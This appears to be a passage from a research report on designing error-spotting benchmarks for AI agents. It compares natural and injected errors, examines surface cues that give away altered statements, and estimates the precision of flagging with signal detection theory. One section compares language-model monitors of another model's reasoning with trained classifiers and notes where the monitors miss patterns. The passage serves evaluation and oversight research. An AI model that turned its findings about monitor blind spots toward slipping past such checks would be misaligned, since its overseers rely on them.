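*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of natural and injected errors. In the natural failures of Who&When, decisive errors come mostly near the start of the run. To get more data, the researchers had multi-agent systems solve mathematics problems, restarted them from a random step with an instruction to make a certain kind of error, and kept the runs that failed. They resampled these runs to create separate sets in which most errors came early,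 in the middle or late.

Their methods return a continuous stretch of the run rather than a single step. The stretch should contain the decisive error 80% of the time, and a better method rules out more of the run. The table shows the average share of the run that each method ruled out when GPT-4o-mini rated the individual steps. The injected errors come from DyLAN, one of the two multi-agent systems.

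| Method | Natural errors | Injected errors, mostly early | Injected errors, mostly late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim the end of the run | 31% | 64% | 20% |
| Choose a block by repeated halving | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Trim both ends | 19% | 17% | 40% |
| Trim the start of the run | 12% | 10% | 53% |

The methods rank in the same order on natural errors and early injected errors, but in the opposite order on late injected errors. The two injected sets use the same tasks, agents and injection procedure, so the error's position causes the reversal. This is partly because trimming the end of a run can work well only if the error is near the start. Models answering multiple-choice questions don't follow a fixed rule like this, so position probably affects their ranking less.

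Injected errors were easier to locate than natural ones even at matched positions. The best method ruled out 64% of the run for early injected errors but only 31% for natural ones. The natural runs also involved different tasks and agents, so the gap can't be attributed to injection alone.

In the research agents' failed runs, first errors clustered at the start and the end, whereas TrajBench's injected errors are usually in the middle. Real errors don't follow one pattern that every test could copy, so a test maker who wants realistic positions should measure where errors occur in the agent's own runs and inject them in the same proportions.

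### Plausibility to a reader

Language models don't always write believable errors when asked. In early experiments for *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found that models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made one that looked unnatural. The researchers thought carefully chosen examples in the prompt might solve the problem, but for their main experiments they used a program that inserted errors by rule.

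More detailed instructions seem to help. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro insert errors into scientific papers. The models sometimes produced superficial mistakes at first, so the researchers told them to write conceptual flaws that fitted the surrounding text. A fresh copy of the same model then checked whether the inserted text revealed that it was an error or only repeated a limitation the paper already acknowledged. It rejected only about 1% of the errors, but a model may be too lenient when checking errors written by another copy of itself.

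Machine learning researchers also reviewed 58 of the planted errors and accepted 57 as genuine scientific errors, but this doesn't show that a scientist would plausibly have made them. In the blind comparison for CORRECT-Error, experts often mistook synthetic runs for genuine ones, which is more direct evidence of plausibility.

Even a perfect result in such a comparison wouldn't show that injected errors resemble real ones in other respects. A reader who judges one run at a time can't notice that a test contains too many errors of one type, or that the errors all occur in the middle of their runs.

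### Effect on later steps

A natural error can influence a run for a long time. In LongRCA Bench, a median of 48 steps followed the decisive error. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tested whether models find these older errors harder to deal with. It gives a model a plan of tool calls, some of which can run in parallel, along with the latest results. The model has to work out what went wrong and revise the plan. On Level 1, the error occurred in the most recent round. On Level 2, errors have carried over into later rounds, or the run contains several errors.

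All 17 model configurations scored lower on Level 2, by between 1 point (GPT-5.2) and 6.7 points (GPT-4o) on a 100-point scale. But the injected part of Level 2 doesn't quite reproduce the way natural errors spread, because the researchers made it by inserting further random errors into runs that already contained one. In the hotel trip, the misread price would naturally lead to the wrong budget and then to the overspending. A random second error might instead be a wrong opening time for a museum, which is unrelated to the price. Some of the drop may therefore come from the number of errors rather than their spread.

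Multiple-choice items can't easily reproduce this spread, because only one of the options may be false.

### Errors that the model would make itself

A model that is good at spotting errors it would never make might still be poor at spotting its own. Wu and colleagues met this problem when they tried to teach three small language models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to correct themselves on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They trained one version of each model only on correct solutions. They trained the other on data in which a fifth of the solutions contained one to four injected errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

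To make the multiplication errors realistic, the researchers looked at the mistakes that such models made and wrote a program to imitate them, for example by not carrying a digit. They then collected 100 solutions with natural errors from each model and had the program generate 10,000 errors for the step where each solution first went wrong. The program reproduced the exact natural error at least once in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

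Allowing 10,000 attempts makes this a lenient test, because a mistake that the program makes on average once in 2,000 attempts has a more than 99% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993). But the program produced many natural errors much more often than that. For about 70% of the errors from Qwen2.5, it generated the exact mistake in more than 15% of attempts.

The models trained on injected errors were much worse at recognizing natural errors, which came from the versions trained only on correct solutions.

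| Model and task | Injected errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The models did not always fix the errors they recognized, either. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of injected errors but only 40% of natural ones, and it sometimes flagged a mistake and then repeated it. The extra training raised final-answer accuracy by less than 5 percentage points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third.

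Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the context in which the errors appear. A model makes a mistake where it gives the wrong step a high probability, whereas the program inserted the same kinds of mistakes at random places. This explanation fits the multiplication results well. The Sudoku results are harder to interpret because the researchers compared injected errors with natural ones only for multiplication.

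The models had been trained on injected errors, so it is not surprising that they recognized those more easily than natural ones. The study doesn't establish that a model without such training would do the same. It also found that an injected error can match a natural one exactly and still occur where the model would not have made it. A test maker who compares only the wording of the errors would miss that difference.

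### Repeating an experiment with natural errors

One way to find out whether these differences matter is to repeat an experiment with natural errors. Han and colleagues did this for one of their results. With injected errors in the simulated shop, their main checker caught 76.5% when it reviewed one action at a time and 89.5% when it reviewed three, a rise of 13 percentage points. (It also rejected more correct plans.)

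They then collected plans in which an agent had made its own errors. In the 31 cases they could compare, reviewing three actions instead of one raised the catch rate by 9.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.2 to 25.8. For a second collection, they let the agent respond more randomly. This provided 99 cases, in which the catch rate rose by 7.1 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 15.2.

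Both estimates point in the same direction as the result for injected errors, but both intervals include zero as well as the 13-point rise, so the natural errors neither confirm nor contradict the earlier result. If the true rise is about 7 points and the results vary as much as in the larger collection, the researchers would need roughly 260 cases for an 80% chance of getting an interval that excludes zero.

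They also tried to use natural errors from an existing set of human-labeled runs, but for their experiment they had to hide the results of the actions under review. In natural runs, later actions often depend on those results. When the checker had to review three or more actions, between 83% and 100% of the cases contained an action it couldn't judge without the hidden results. Multiple-choice items built from natural errors can have the same problem.

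### Planted and real errors in scientific papers

Scientific papers are a useful comparison because researchers have built benchmarks from both planted and real errors. For FLAWS, Xi and colleagues started with 623 machine-learning papers accepted at a 2025 conference. GPT 5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro listed each paper's main claims and planted an error that undermined one of them, changing several passages if necessary. A fresh copy of the same model then tried to find the error, and the researchers discarded any it found or judged too easy. 7% of GPT 5's errors and 39% of Gemini's passed these checks. The finished benchmark has 713 paper-error pairs.

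The model under test reads the whole paper and returns up to ten passages, starting with the one it considers most seriously wrong. It succeeds if any of them matches the planted error. GPT 5 found 39.1% of the errors with ten guesses, 19.2% with three and 9.0% with one. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 found 35.2% with ten guesses, and Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found between 19.8% and 23.4%. Part of the gap between models comes from how many guesses they used, since GPT 5 typically returned nine passages and Gemini only four. All five models date from 2025 and have since been superseded.

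SPOT, which Son and colleagues published in May 2025, instead uses 91 real errors from 83 papers. The team found them through authors' notes on papers they had withdrawn and through comments on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published research. Xi and colleagues point out that withdrawn papers may contain errors besides the one their authors reported, and that readers' comments can be wrong.

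A difference between a model's scores on FLAWS and SPOT can't be attributed to planted errors alone, because the benchmarks also select their errors differently and use different kinds of papers. FLAWS keeps errors that a model failed to find, so its scores describe unusually hard errors. SPOT contains only errors that somebody noticed and reported. FLAWS also covers only machine learning and uses papers that had passed peer review.

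The scoring rules also have to match. FLAWS gives credit if one of ten passages is correct and doesn't penalize the nine wrong ones, so a benchmark that counted false alarms would score the same answers very differently. SPOT is also small. If errors are independent, a score of 39% on its 91 errors has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points, compared with ±3.6 on the 713 in FLAWS.

A fair comparison would test the same models on injected and real errors in papers from the same fields, with the same prompt and scoring. It would also apply the same difficulty filter to both sets, or to neither.

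### Benchmarks with natural errors

ParaRecover's 10,626 items include both real errors, from runs the researchers selected by hand, and errors of 14 types that they injected into correct runs. All 14 types also occurred in real runs of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. The most common were wrong parameter types, invalid parameter values, unnecessary tool calls and missing tool calls.

Guan and colleagues' main results give scores by level and by type of error, but not separately for natural and injected errors. That comparison would be valuable because both kinds share the same tasks, rules and scoring. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, which covers both the diagnosis and the revised plan, with 69.2 on Level 1 and 66.9 on Level 2. GPT-5.2 led on diagnosis alone, the part closest to error-spotting, with 81.8 and 80.8.

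TELBench, the benchmark from *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, uses only natural errors. It began with 2,790 runs by research agents, divided into segments such as a search or a check of a source. Two language models suggested which segments contained errors, and seven human experts checked the suggestions against the full run. The experts each spent over 300 hours, a combined average of at least 45 minutes per run.

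TELBench contains 1,000 of the 1,890 runs in which errors were found. Every item had to contain a clearly bounded error, the evidence needed to verify it, and enough harmless activity to make the error hard to find. These requirements are sensible, but the errors that meet them are no longer a representative sample. Natural errors that are ambiguous or leave no evidence in the record are missing from TELBench, as they would be from a benchmark with injected errors.

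The task was difficult for models. When the researchers simply asked them to find the errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the first faulty segment in 15.7% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 14.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result, 24.1%, using a method that lists the agent's claims, checks the evidence for each, and traces which later steps relied on them. On the 400 hardest items, the same model and method scored 12.0%.

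Gemini 2.5 Pro also produced a third of the original runs. Researchers could test whether it has particular trouble with its own errors, without injecting any, by comparing its accuracy on its own runs with its accuracy on other models' runs, and with other checkers' accuracy on the same runs.

### Two tests for a benchmark builder

A test builder who has some natural errors can check how closely the injected ones resemble them, for example by training a classifier to tell the two apart. Both sets should come from the same agent and similar tasks, since the classifier could otherwise succeed by recognizing the tasks. The builder should also measure the classifier's accuracy on tasks not used in training.

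The result limits how far a model's scores on the two sets can differ. Suppose a model answers 80% of injected items correctly but only 50% of natural ones. Somebody could then guess "injected" whenever the model was right and "natural" whenever it was wrong. On an equal mix of items, this would be correct 65% of the time, because (0.80 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.65. The best possible classifier must do at least as well. If its accuracy is *a*, then for any model:

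|score on injected items − score on natural items| ≤ 2*a* − 1

If the best possible classifier were right only 55% of the time when telling injected errors from real ones, no model's scores on the two kinds could differ by more than 10 percentage points. A builder can't be sure that a better classifier doesn't exist, so a result near 50% is encouraging but not proof. High accuracy may be harmless, because the classifier may be using something that makes no difference to the models, such as formatting. To find out what it is using, the builder can train separate classifiers on the type of error, its position and its wording.

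The other test is to *compare how models rank* on the two sets. This suits benchmarks whose main purpose is to compare models, since scores can be higher on one set without changing the order. A common measure of agreement between the rankings is Kendall's τ. It is the number of pairs of models that are in the same order on both sets, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed.

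Feng and colleagues' results show how much τ can vary. For the four methods in the earlier table, τ between natural errors and early injected errors is 1, and between natural errors and late injected errors it is −1. (Some of the methods are only a point or two apart, so their order could easily change.)

FLAWS used two models, GPT 5 and Gemini, to plant errors. All five models tested scored lower on GPT 5's errors than on Gemini's, by 7 to 13 percentage points with ten guesses, but they ranked in the same order on both. Both sets of errors were artificial, so the ranking might still differ on real ones.

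Small samples can also make rankings differ by chance. If one model scores 70% and another 65% on 200 natural errors, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of about ±9 points, treating the scores as independent. Builders should therefore resample the items and report how much τ varies.

### Whether unrealistic errors can still diagnose a weakness

Some researchers might argue that errors don't need to be realistic for a test to be useful. Hearing tests use pure tones, which people seldom encounter in everyday life, to find which frequencies a person can't hear. By injecting errors, a test maker can likewise change one thing at a time and see which errors a model misses. Han and colleagues paired each faulty plan with a correct one that differed in only one action. They could not have done this with natural runs, in which the length of the plan, the type of error and its position all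 vary together.

A low score on injected errors suggests that a model will also do badly on natural ones only if the injected errors are no harder to spot. FLAWS doesn't meet this condition, since it deliberately removes the easy errors. A high score is not enough to show that a model will do well on natural errors. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, did far better on the injected errors in Who&When Pro than on the natural ones in Who&When.

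Comparisons between conditions may carry over to natural errors better than the scores themselves. If models catch fewer injected errors of one type than another, they may also catch fewer natural errors of that type. This is plausible for ParaRecover, where unnecessary tool calls were the hardest type to diagnose on Level 1 for both models that Guan and colleagues examined in detail. GPT-4o-mini scored 31.9 on unnecessary calls and 57.4 on incorrect parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 69.3 and 84.3. Unnecessary calls are also among the most common natural errors, so this weakness probably matters in practice. Repeating the comparison separately for natural and injected errors would test the argument directly. The nearest published test, Han and colleagues' experiment with natural errors, was inconclusive.

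The argument for injecting errors is most convincing when the errors are rare but serious. An agent that changes the wrong customer's order could do real harm, though none of the 113 natural errors was of this kind. If such mistakes made up 1% of natural errors, a test maker would need about 4,000 natural errors to find 40 examples, the number that Han and colleagues injected. Injecting them makes sense, as long as the test maker reports the results separately and doesn't let them count for a fifth of the overall score.

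## Clues that reveal the altered statement

A model can sometimes pick out the altered statement without checking any reasoning, because the alteration left a *surface cue*, a difference in wording that gives the statement away. Error-spotting items are especially prone to surface cues because the agent usually writes the correct statements, while a second model or a program writes the false one.

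Suppose a test maker asks a language model to write the false statement in the hotel item, and the options come out like this:

- A. Lodging for the trip costs $280.
- B. The listed rate of $140 clearly covers the traveler's entire two-night stay.
- C. After lodging, $420 of the budget remains.

Option B has about twice as many words as the others. It is also the only one with a word like "clearly", and it sounds more like a brochure than an agent's notes. A model could choose it without seeing the search result. The test maker can fix the item by shortening B to "The $140 covers both nights", which matches the other two in length and tone.

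| Cue | How it could appear in the hotel item | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The false statement is twice as long as the others | Shorten it, or lengthen some correct statements |
| Tone | Only the false statement is formal | Reword all the options in one style |
| Certainty | Only the false statement contains "clearly" | Remove the word, or use it in correct statements too |
| Rewriter's style | The false statement contains a model's favorite phrases | Have the same model reword every option |
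| Clash with neighboring text | The next step still puts lodging at $280 | Leave that step out of the context |
| Topic | The false statement is about museums and the rest are about the hotel | Take all the options from the same part of the run |

### How much cues can add to a score

Suppose each item has four options, and 60% of the items contain a cue that gives away the altered statement. A model that always follows the cue and guesses on the remaining items would have an expected score of 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70 without checking any of the reasoning steps.

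More generally, a model that is certain of the answer on a share *a* of the items and guesses among *k* options on the others scores:

*a* + (1 − *a*)/*k*

*ArchitectureIQ* (2026), which tests models' intuitions about training, uses this formula to separate judgment from guessing. The formula closely fitted the results of four models as the number of options varied from one to ten. But it gives the same score whether a model is certain because it checked the reasoning or because it noticed a cue. A model that can check 60% of the items and guesses on the rest also scores 70%.

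Cues also make models look more alike. Without cues, a model that can check 60% of the items scores 70%, and a model that can check only 20% scores 40%. If 60% of the items, chosen at random, then gain a cue that both models follow, their scores rise to 88% and 76%, and the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 12.

### What models can do with the options alone

Most of the evidence on surface cues comes from ordinary multiple-choice tests, in which the correct answer is a true statement and the other options are false. Researchers show a model the options without the question and check whether it scores above chance.

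*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four models on three multiple-choice tests, showing them the answer choices without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model did better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer position, in one case by 33 percentage points. The highest score, 58.5%, was on HellaSwag, the only one of the three tests in which people had written the correct answers and a language model had written the wrong ones. The models are long out of date, but this detail still matters for error-spotting, because the items have a similar split if the agent wrote the correct statements and a rewriting model wrote the false one.

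Training helps a model find such cues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on items not used in training. The last column of the table shows the values obtained by applying the formula above to their results.

| Test | Chance | Score from options alone | Implied share of items with a cue |
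|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

These shares are rough because real cues often only make an option more likely, but the comparison between MMLU and MMLU-Pro is still informative. MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten, with distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo. The options-only score went up, even though the extra options should have made guessing harder.

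*PARALLAX* (2026) examines datasets that pair correct answers with planted hallucinations, using a baseline that compares only the words in the two. The baseline scored 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset and 0.71 on MedHallu, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It compares each hallucinated answer with a reference answer, which a model taking a test would not have, so the scores show that the texts differ but not how easily a model could exploit the difference.

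Models can score well on the options alone by reasoning about them as well as by using surface cues. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 newer models the answer options without the questions, and all of them beat chance. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. The researchers also read some of the models' written reasoning. Some of it relied on superficial features, as when a model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. But the models also recalled facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves, and inferred the missing question. When models tried to reconstruct the question on ARC, they recovered its meaning in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered incorrectly.

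Even without context, a model can narrow the repaired hotel item down to A and B, because they contradict each other. A random guess between them would be right half the time, but B is the better guess because $280 is exactly twice $140, and $280 and $420 add up to a round $700. A model can reason this way without checking the agent's claim against the search result.

### Option positions and labels

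Some models favor particular positions or letters. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* by putting the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, and so on. When models answered directly, the accuracy gap between the best and worst position was 3.6 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 15.3 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised Qwen3-1.7B's gap to 56.9 points. Models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected.

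A tested model's preference for one answer position distorts its score most when the correct answer is often in that position. Language models that write test questions place it unevenly. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that nearly all the models it tested put the correct answer at D too rarely. A program should therefore assign the positions after the wording is final, so that the correct answer appears in each position equally often.

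### Removing the cues

To prevent differences in style, the test maker can have one model reword every option:

1. Take true statements from a single run and alter one of them.
2. Send each statement to the same model in a separate request, with the same instruction to reword it without changing its meaning. Do not say which one is false.
3. Check again that exactly one statement is false, because the model may have corrected the error or introduced another.
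4. Compare the lengths of the options with a program, and revise any that stand out.
5. Shuffle the options.

*RECON* (Arya, 2026), a test of how well agents remember long documents, uses a related procedure. Its 1,604 questions, about a quarter of them multiple-choice with a single answer, concern invented criminal, medical and financial cases. A program determines the answers, and language models write the prose. In one stage, a model replaces weak distractors with false alternatives from the same case. It is instructed to keep all the options within the same range of length, tone, structure and detail, and to leave the correct option unchanged. Leaving one option unchanged would be risky in an error-spotting test, because that option could stand out from the reworded ones. In RECON, however, a later stage rewords the questions and all their options.

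Instructions like these don't always work. In one of RECON's published examples, picking the longest option gives the right answer, because the correct option lists all ten steps of an evidence trail while each of the five distractors is about a sentence long.

Length rules can also create new cues. *OmniReasoner* (2026), which includes questions about long videos, requires all four options to be within 10% to 15% of each other in length, and the correct answer to be neither the longest nor the shortest. If every item follows this rule exactly, a guesser can rule out the longest and shortest options and score 50%. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), a model lengthens one or two distractors if the correct answer is longer than every other option, but leaves the item alone if it finds no medically safe edit. If every such item were repaired, a guesser could rule out the longest option and score 33%. It is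 better for the correct answer to be the longest of four options in about a quarter of items and the shortest in another quarter.

Clues such as an option's length can also lower scores. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that models that work with images tend to choose longer options. If a model does the same in an error-spotting test, it will lose points whenever the longest option is a correct statement rather than the faulty one.

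When all the options come from the same run, their topics seldom reveal which one was altered. *STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,885 procedures from the how-to website wikiHow, with a median of four steps. In its error-spotting task, the researchers replace one step with a step from another procedure, and the model has to say which step is wrong. Because the inserted step's topic could give it away, they choose it from the same category and look for one that closely resembles the procedure as a whole, so that a baking step doesn't turn up in instructions for changing a tire. The inserted step also comes from wikiHow, so it doesn't carry the style of a rewriting model.

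The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, found the wrong step in 71.1% of procedures. It could have found some of these by topic, since a step from another recipe may mention an ingredient that appears nowhere else. Its accuracy was 68.5% on procedures with four steps and 80.3% on those with nine or more, even though longer procedures give it more steps to choose from. The extra steps may make one from another procedure stand out, but longer procedures also differ in other ways. Running the task without the procedure's title would help show how much the model relies on topic. Error-spotting items can avoid such clues more easily, because the altered statement can keep the names and subject of the original.

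Balepur and colleagues removed a topic cue from one of the ordinary questions they studied. The question was what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine, the correct answer, because it was the only object not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. This is a single case, but it shows how reading a model's reasoning can reveal which option to change.

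### Control tests

After these repairs, the test maker still has to check whether any cues remain. The simplest control is to show a model the options without the context. Its score should be close to chance, which is 25% with four options. If it is higher, the next step is to find out why. *BenchMarker* (2026), a set of tools for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, has the model explain its choice and guess the missing question, and a second model judges whether the guess matches the real one. In an error-spotting test, the model could instead guess what the agent was doing and what the tool results showed.

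Some test makers also use this control to discard items. Arya had three models attempt every RECON question without the case file and removed the 190 (11.8%) that at least two models answered correctly. Chance alone can cause many such removals, because at least two of three models guessing independently on four-option items will be right 15.6% of the time (3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³), even if no item has a cue. Arya reduced this problem by letting the models decline to answer.

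The test maker can also *keep the context but remove the task*. In the hotel item, this would hide the budget and the length of the trip but leave the search result. A model could still reject "The $140 covers both nights" from the search result alone. A high score would then be legitimate, but it would show that the item doesn't test whether the model understands the task. If the test maker also hides the tool results, only the surrounding reasoning remains. This version can reveal a clash in tone, or a contradiction that arose because the test maker changed one statement but not the ones that depend on it.

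Another control is to train a simple text classifier to tell altered statements from unaltered ones. The classifier often uses TF-IDF, which represents each statement by its words and gives more weight to words that are rare in the rest of the collection. For each item, it picks the option it rates most likely to be altered. As with the classifier that compares injected and natural errors, the test items should come from tasks not used in training.

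To check whether the rewriter's style gives away the altered statement, the test maker can have the rewriter reword one true statement without changing its meaning and leave the others as the agent wrote them. The test maker then asks a model which statement is false, although none is. With four options, the model should choose the reworded statement about 25% of the time if style has no effect. If it does so 45% of the time, the rewording is influencing its choice. This check works only if someone has confirmed that the reworded statements are still true.

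*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) uses a narrower version of this control, which inserts one word typical of language models into a claim and changes nothing else. Switching to a different rewriting model may not help much, since *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that distractors from different language models resembled each other and were generally unlike those written by people. The difference between altered and original statements may be smaller in error-spotting items, where a language model also wrote the originals.

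### Why language models are not enough as a control

A test maker might run only the first control, asking a strong language model to guess from the options. Research on *monitors*, models that check another model's reasoning for particular signs, suggests that this could miss cues. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 as a monitor with simple trained classifiers on nine tasks involving reasoning chains. One classifier used TF-IDF on the text, and three used a model's internal activations. The best classifier beat the best version of the monitor on six of the nine tasks.

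In one task, the methods had to predict whether the model Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Longer reasoning chains are more likely to be near their end, so the researchers balanced the lengths in the test set to remove that cue. The classifiers still did far better than GPT-5.2, which predicted that Qwen3-32B would stop in 67% to 100% of cases, depending on the set-up. The true figure was 50%.

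The result shows that a trained classifier can pick up patterns that a language model misses when it reads the same chain, so a test maker should use both to look for such clues. Most of the tasks were about predicting a model's behavior or detecting the effects of an intervention, so the result does not show that classifiers are better at spotting errors. It also does not show that the classifiers relied on surface cues, since three of the four used internal activations, and even word frequencies can carry relevant information. The comparison tested only one monitor model, which received a handful of examples, while the classifiers were trained on many more.

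### Why passing the controls is not proof

A control can show that a cue exists, but a score near chance doesn't rule one out, because a better classifier might find it. For example, other researchers had selected a cleaner subset of HellaSwag, called GoldenSwag, on which models scored lower when prompted with the options alone. But when Chandak and colleagues trained their model on the options, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag itself.

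Small tests can also miss cues. On 400 four-option items, a score of exactly 25% has a margin of error of about ±4.2 percentage points, so by the formula for guessing, nearly 6% of items could still contain a cue (0.042 / 0.75). Some cues appear only when the model sees the options together with the agent's earlier steps. For example, a statement may call a hotel by a different name than those steps do.

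Failing a control is not conclusive either. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model may not use such shortcuts when it also sees the question. To find out whether a cue affects the real scores, a test maker could remove it from a random half of the items and compare scores on the two halves.

A more reliable approach is to make cues in the options useless by design. Balepur and colleagues recommended in 2024 that test makers consider paired questions, which are nearly identical but have different answers. The hotel item could become such a pair, with these options in both versions:

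- A. Lodging for the trip costs $280.
- B. The $140 covers both nights.
- C. The trip lasts two nights.

In one version, the search result gives $140 as the price per night, so statement B is false. In the other, it gives $140 as the total for two nights, so statement A is false. A model that ignores the context and always gives the same answer can get at most one version right, so it scores zero if the test gives credit only when both answers are correct. Recognizing the rewriter's style doesn't help either, because the agent wrote the false statement in the second version.

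*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) uses a related format in which several questions about the same text share one pool of options. Gemma 3 27B's score on QuALITY, a reading test, fell from 80.8% to 66.9% in this format, though some of the drop comes from having more options.

Pairing does not remove cues from the context. If the test maker clumsily edits only the second search result, a model could learn that an odd-looking search result means the agent's original statement is the false one.

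## Choosing one wrong statement versus judging every statement

Even an item with no surface cues helps the model a good deal. Error-spotting items use *forced choice*, meaning the model must pick one of the options, so it knows that exactly one of a few candidates is faulty. A model checking an agent's real run doesn't know this, because the run might contain no errors or dozens of them, and they could be anywhere. In the coding study that extracted claims from agents' reasoning, a run contained 191 claims on average, and about 9.6% of all claims were faulty.

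In the hotel item, a model can correctly choose B, "The $140 covers both nights", without judging it false. Suppose it gives A a 10% chance of being false, B 30% and C 15%. In a forced choice, it picks B and gets the point. If asked about each statement separately, it would call all three correct and miss the error. A model that is confident that A and C are true can also pick B by elimination, without examining it.

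### The correction for guessing

The simplest adjustment removes lucky guesses by running the earlier formula for guessing in reverse. If a model scores *a* on items with *k* options, then

corrected score = (*a* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

A score of 70% on four-option questions becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60% after correction for guessing. The same score becomes 40% with two options and about 67% with ten.

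Like the earlier formula, this correction assumes that a model either identifies the answer or guesses at random, but real models often have partial information. A model that always rules out two of four options and then guesses scores 50%. The correction turns this into 33%, although the model never identified the answer without guessing. The correction also doesn't adjust for other help the format gives, such as revealing that there is an error to find.

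### What an 82% score could mean for a whole run

*Signal detection theory* gives a way to estimate how the same model would do without that help. Psychologists developed it to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, such as judging whether a faint tone was present. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applied it to language models answering trivia questions.

We can treat the model as giving every statement a suspicion score. Faulty statements score higher on average than correct ones, but the two groups' scores overlap. The *separation* (usually called sensitivity and written *d*′) is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and it describes how well the model can tell faulty statements from correct ones. To judge statements one at a time, the model also needs a *threshold*, the score above which it flags a statement. A flag on a faulty statement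 is a *hit*, and a flag on a correct one is a *false alarm*. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms.

For the example, assume that the scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that they average 0 for correct statements and 2 for faulty ones. The separation is then 2.

On a four-option item the model needs no threshold, because it picks the statement with the highest score. It is right if the faulty statement scores above all three correct ones:

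Pr(right) = ∫ φ(*x* − 2) Φ(*x*)³ d*x* ≈ 0.82

Here φ(*x* − 2) is the density of the faulty statement's score at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a correct statement scores below *x*. So the model scores about 82%, or 76% after the correction for guessing.

Now give the same model a run of 191 statements, of which 9.6% are faulty, and have it flag statements one by one with the threshold midway between the two averages, at 1:

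1. The run contains 191 × 0.096 ≈ 18.3 faulty statements and 172.7 correct ones.
2. A faulty statement scores above 1 with probability Φ(1) ≈ 0.841. A correct statement does so with probability 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 0.159.
3. The model raises 18.3 × 0.841 ≈ 15 true alarms and 172.7 × 0.159 ≈ 27 false ones.
4. Its *precision*, the share of flagged statements that are faulty, is 15.4 / (15.4 + 27.4) ≈ 36%.

A person who followed up every flag would therefore find nothing wrong almost two times out of three, mainly because correct statements outnumber faulty ones by more than nine to one. On a test with equal numbers of each, the same model and threshold would have a precision of 84%.

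A stricter threshold raises the precision, but the model then misses more errors.

| Threshold | True alarms (of 18.3 faults) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 | 53 | 24% |
| 1.0 | 15 | 27 | 36% |
| 1.5 | 13 | 12 | 52% |
| 2.0 | 9 | 4 | 70% |

All four rows describe a model that scores 82% on four-option items, so that score can't show which row applies.

The short list of candidates also makes the task easier. If a model were told that exactly one of a run's 191 statements was faulty, picking the most suspicious one would be right about 25% of the time. That is far better than guessing but well below 82%.

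### How high a score would have to be

Higher scores help less than one might expect. Cacioli gave three small models 2,000 four-option trivia questions and converted their scores into separations. The models had to find the true answer among false ones, but the conversion works the same way. The table applies those separations to the 191-statement run, always with the threshold at the midpoint.

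| Score on four options | Separation | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.4% | 1.91 | 15 | 29 | 34% |
| 94.5% | 2.85 | 17 | 13 | 56% |
| 97.5% | 3.31 | 17 | 8 | 67% |

Even at 97.5%, a third of the flags would be false. A precision of 90% would require a separation of about 4.5, which corresponds to a score of roughly 99.8% on four options. Few tests can measure differences in that range, because a handful of mislabeled items, like those in TrajBench, would hide them.

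### How much depends on the assumptions

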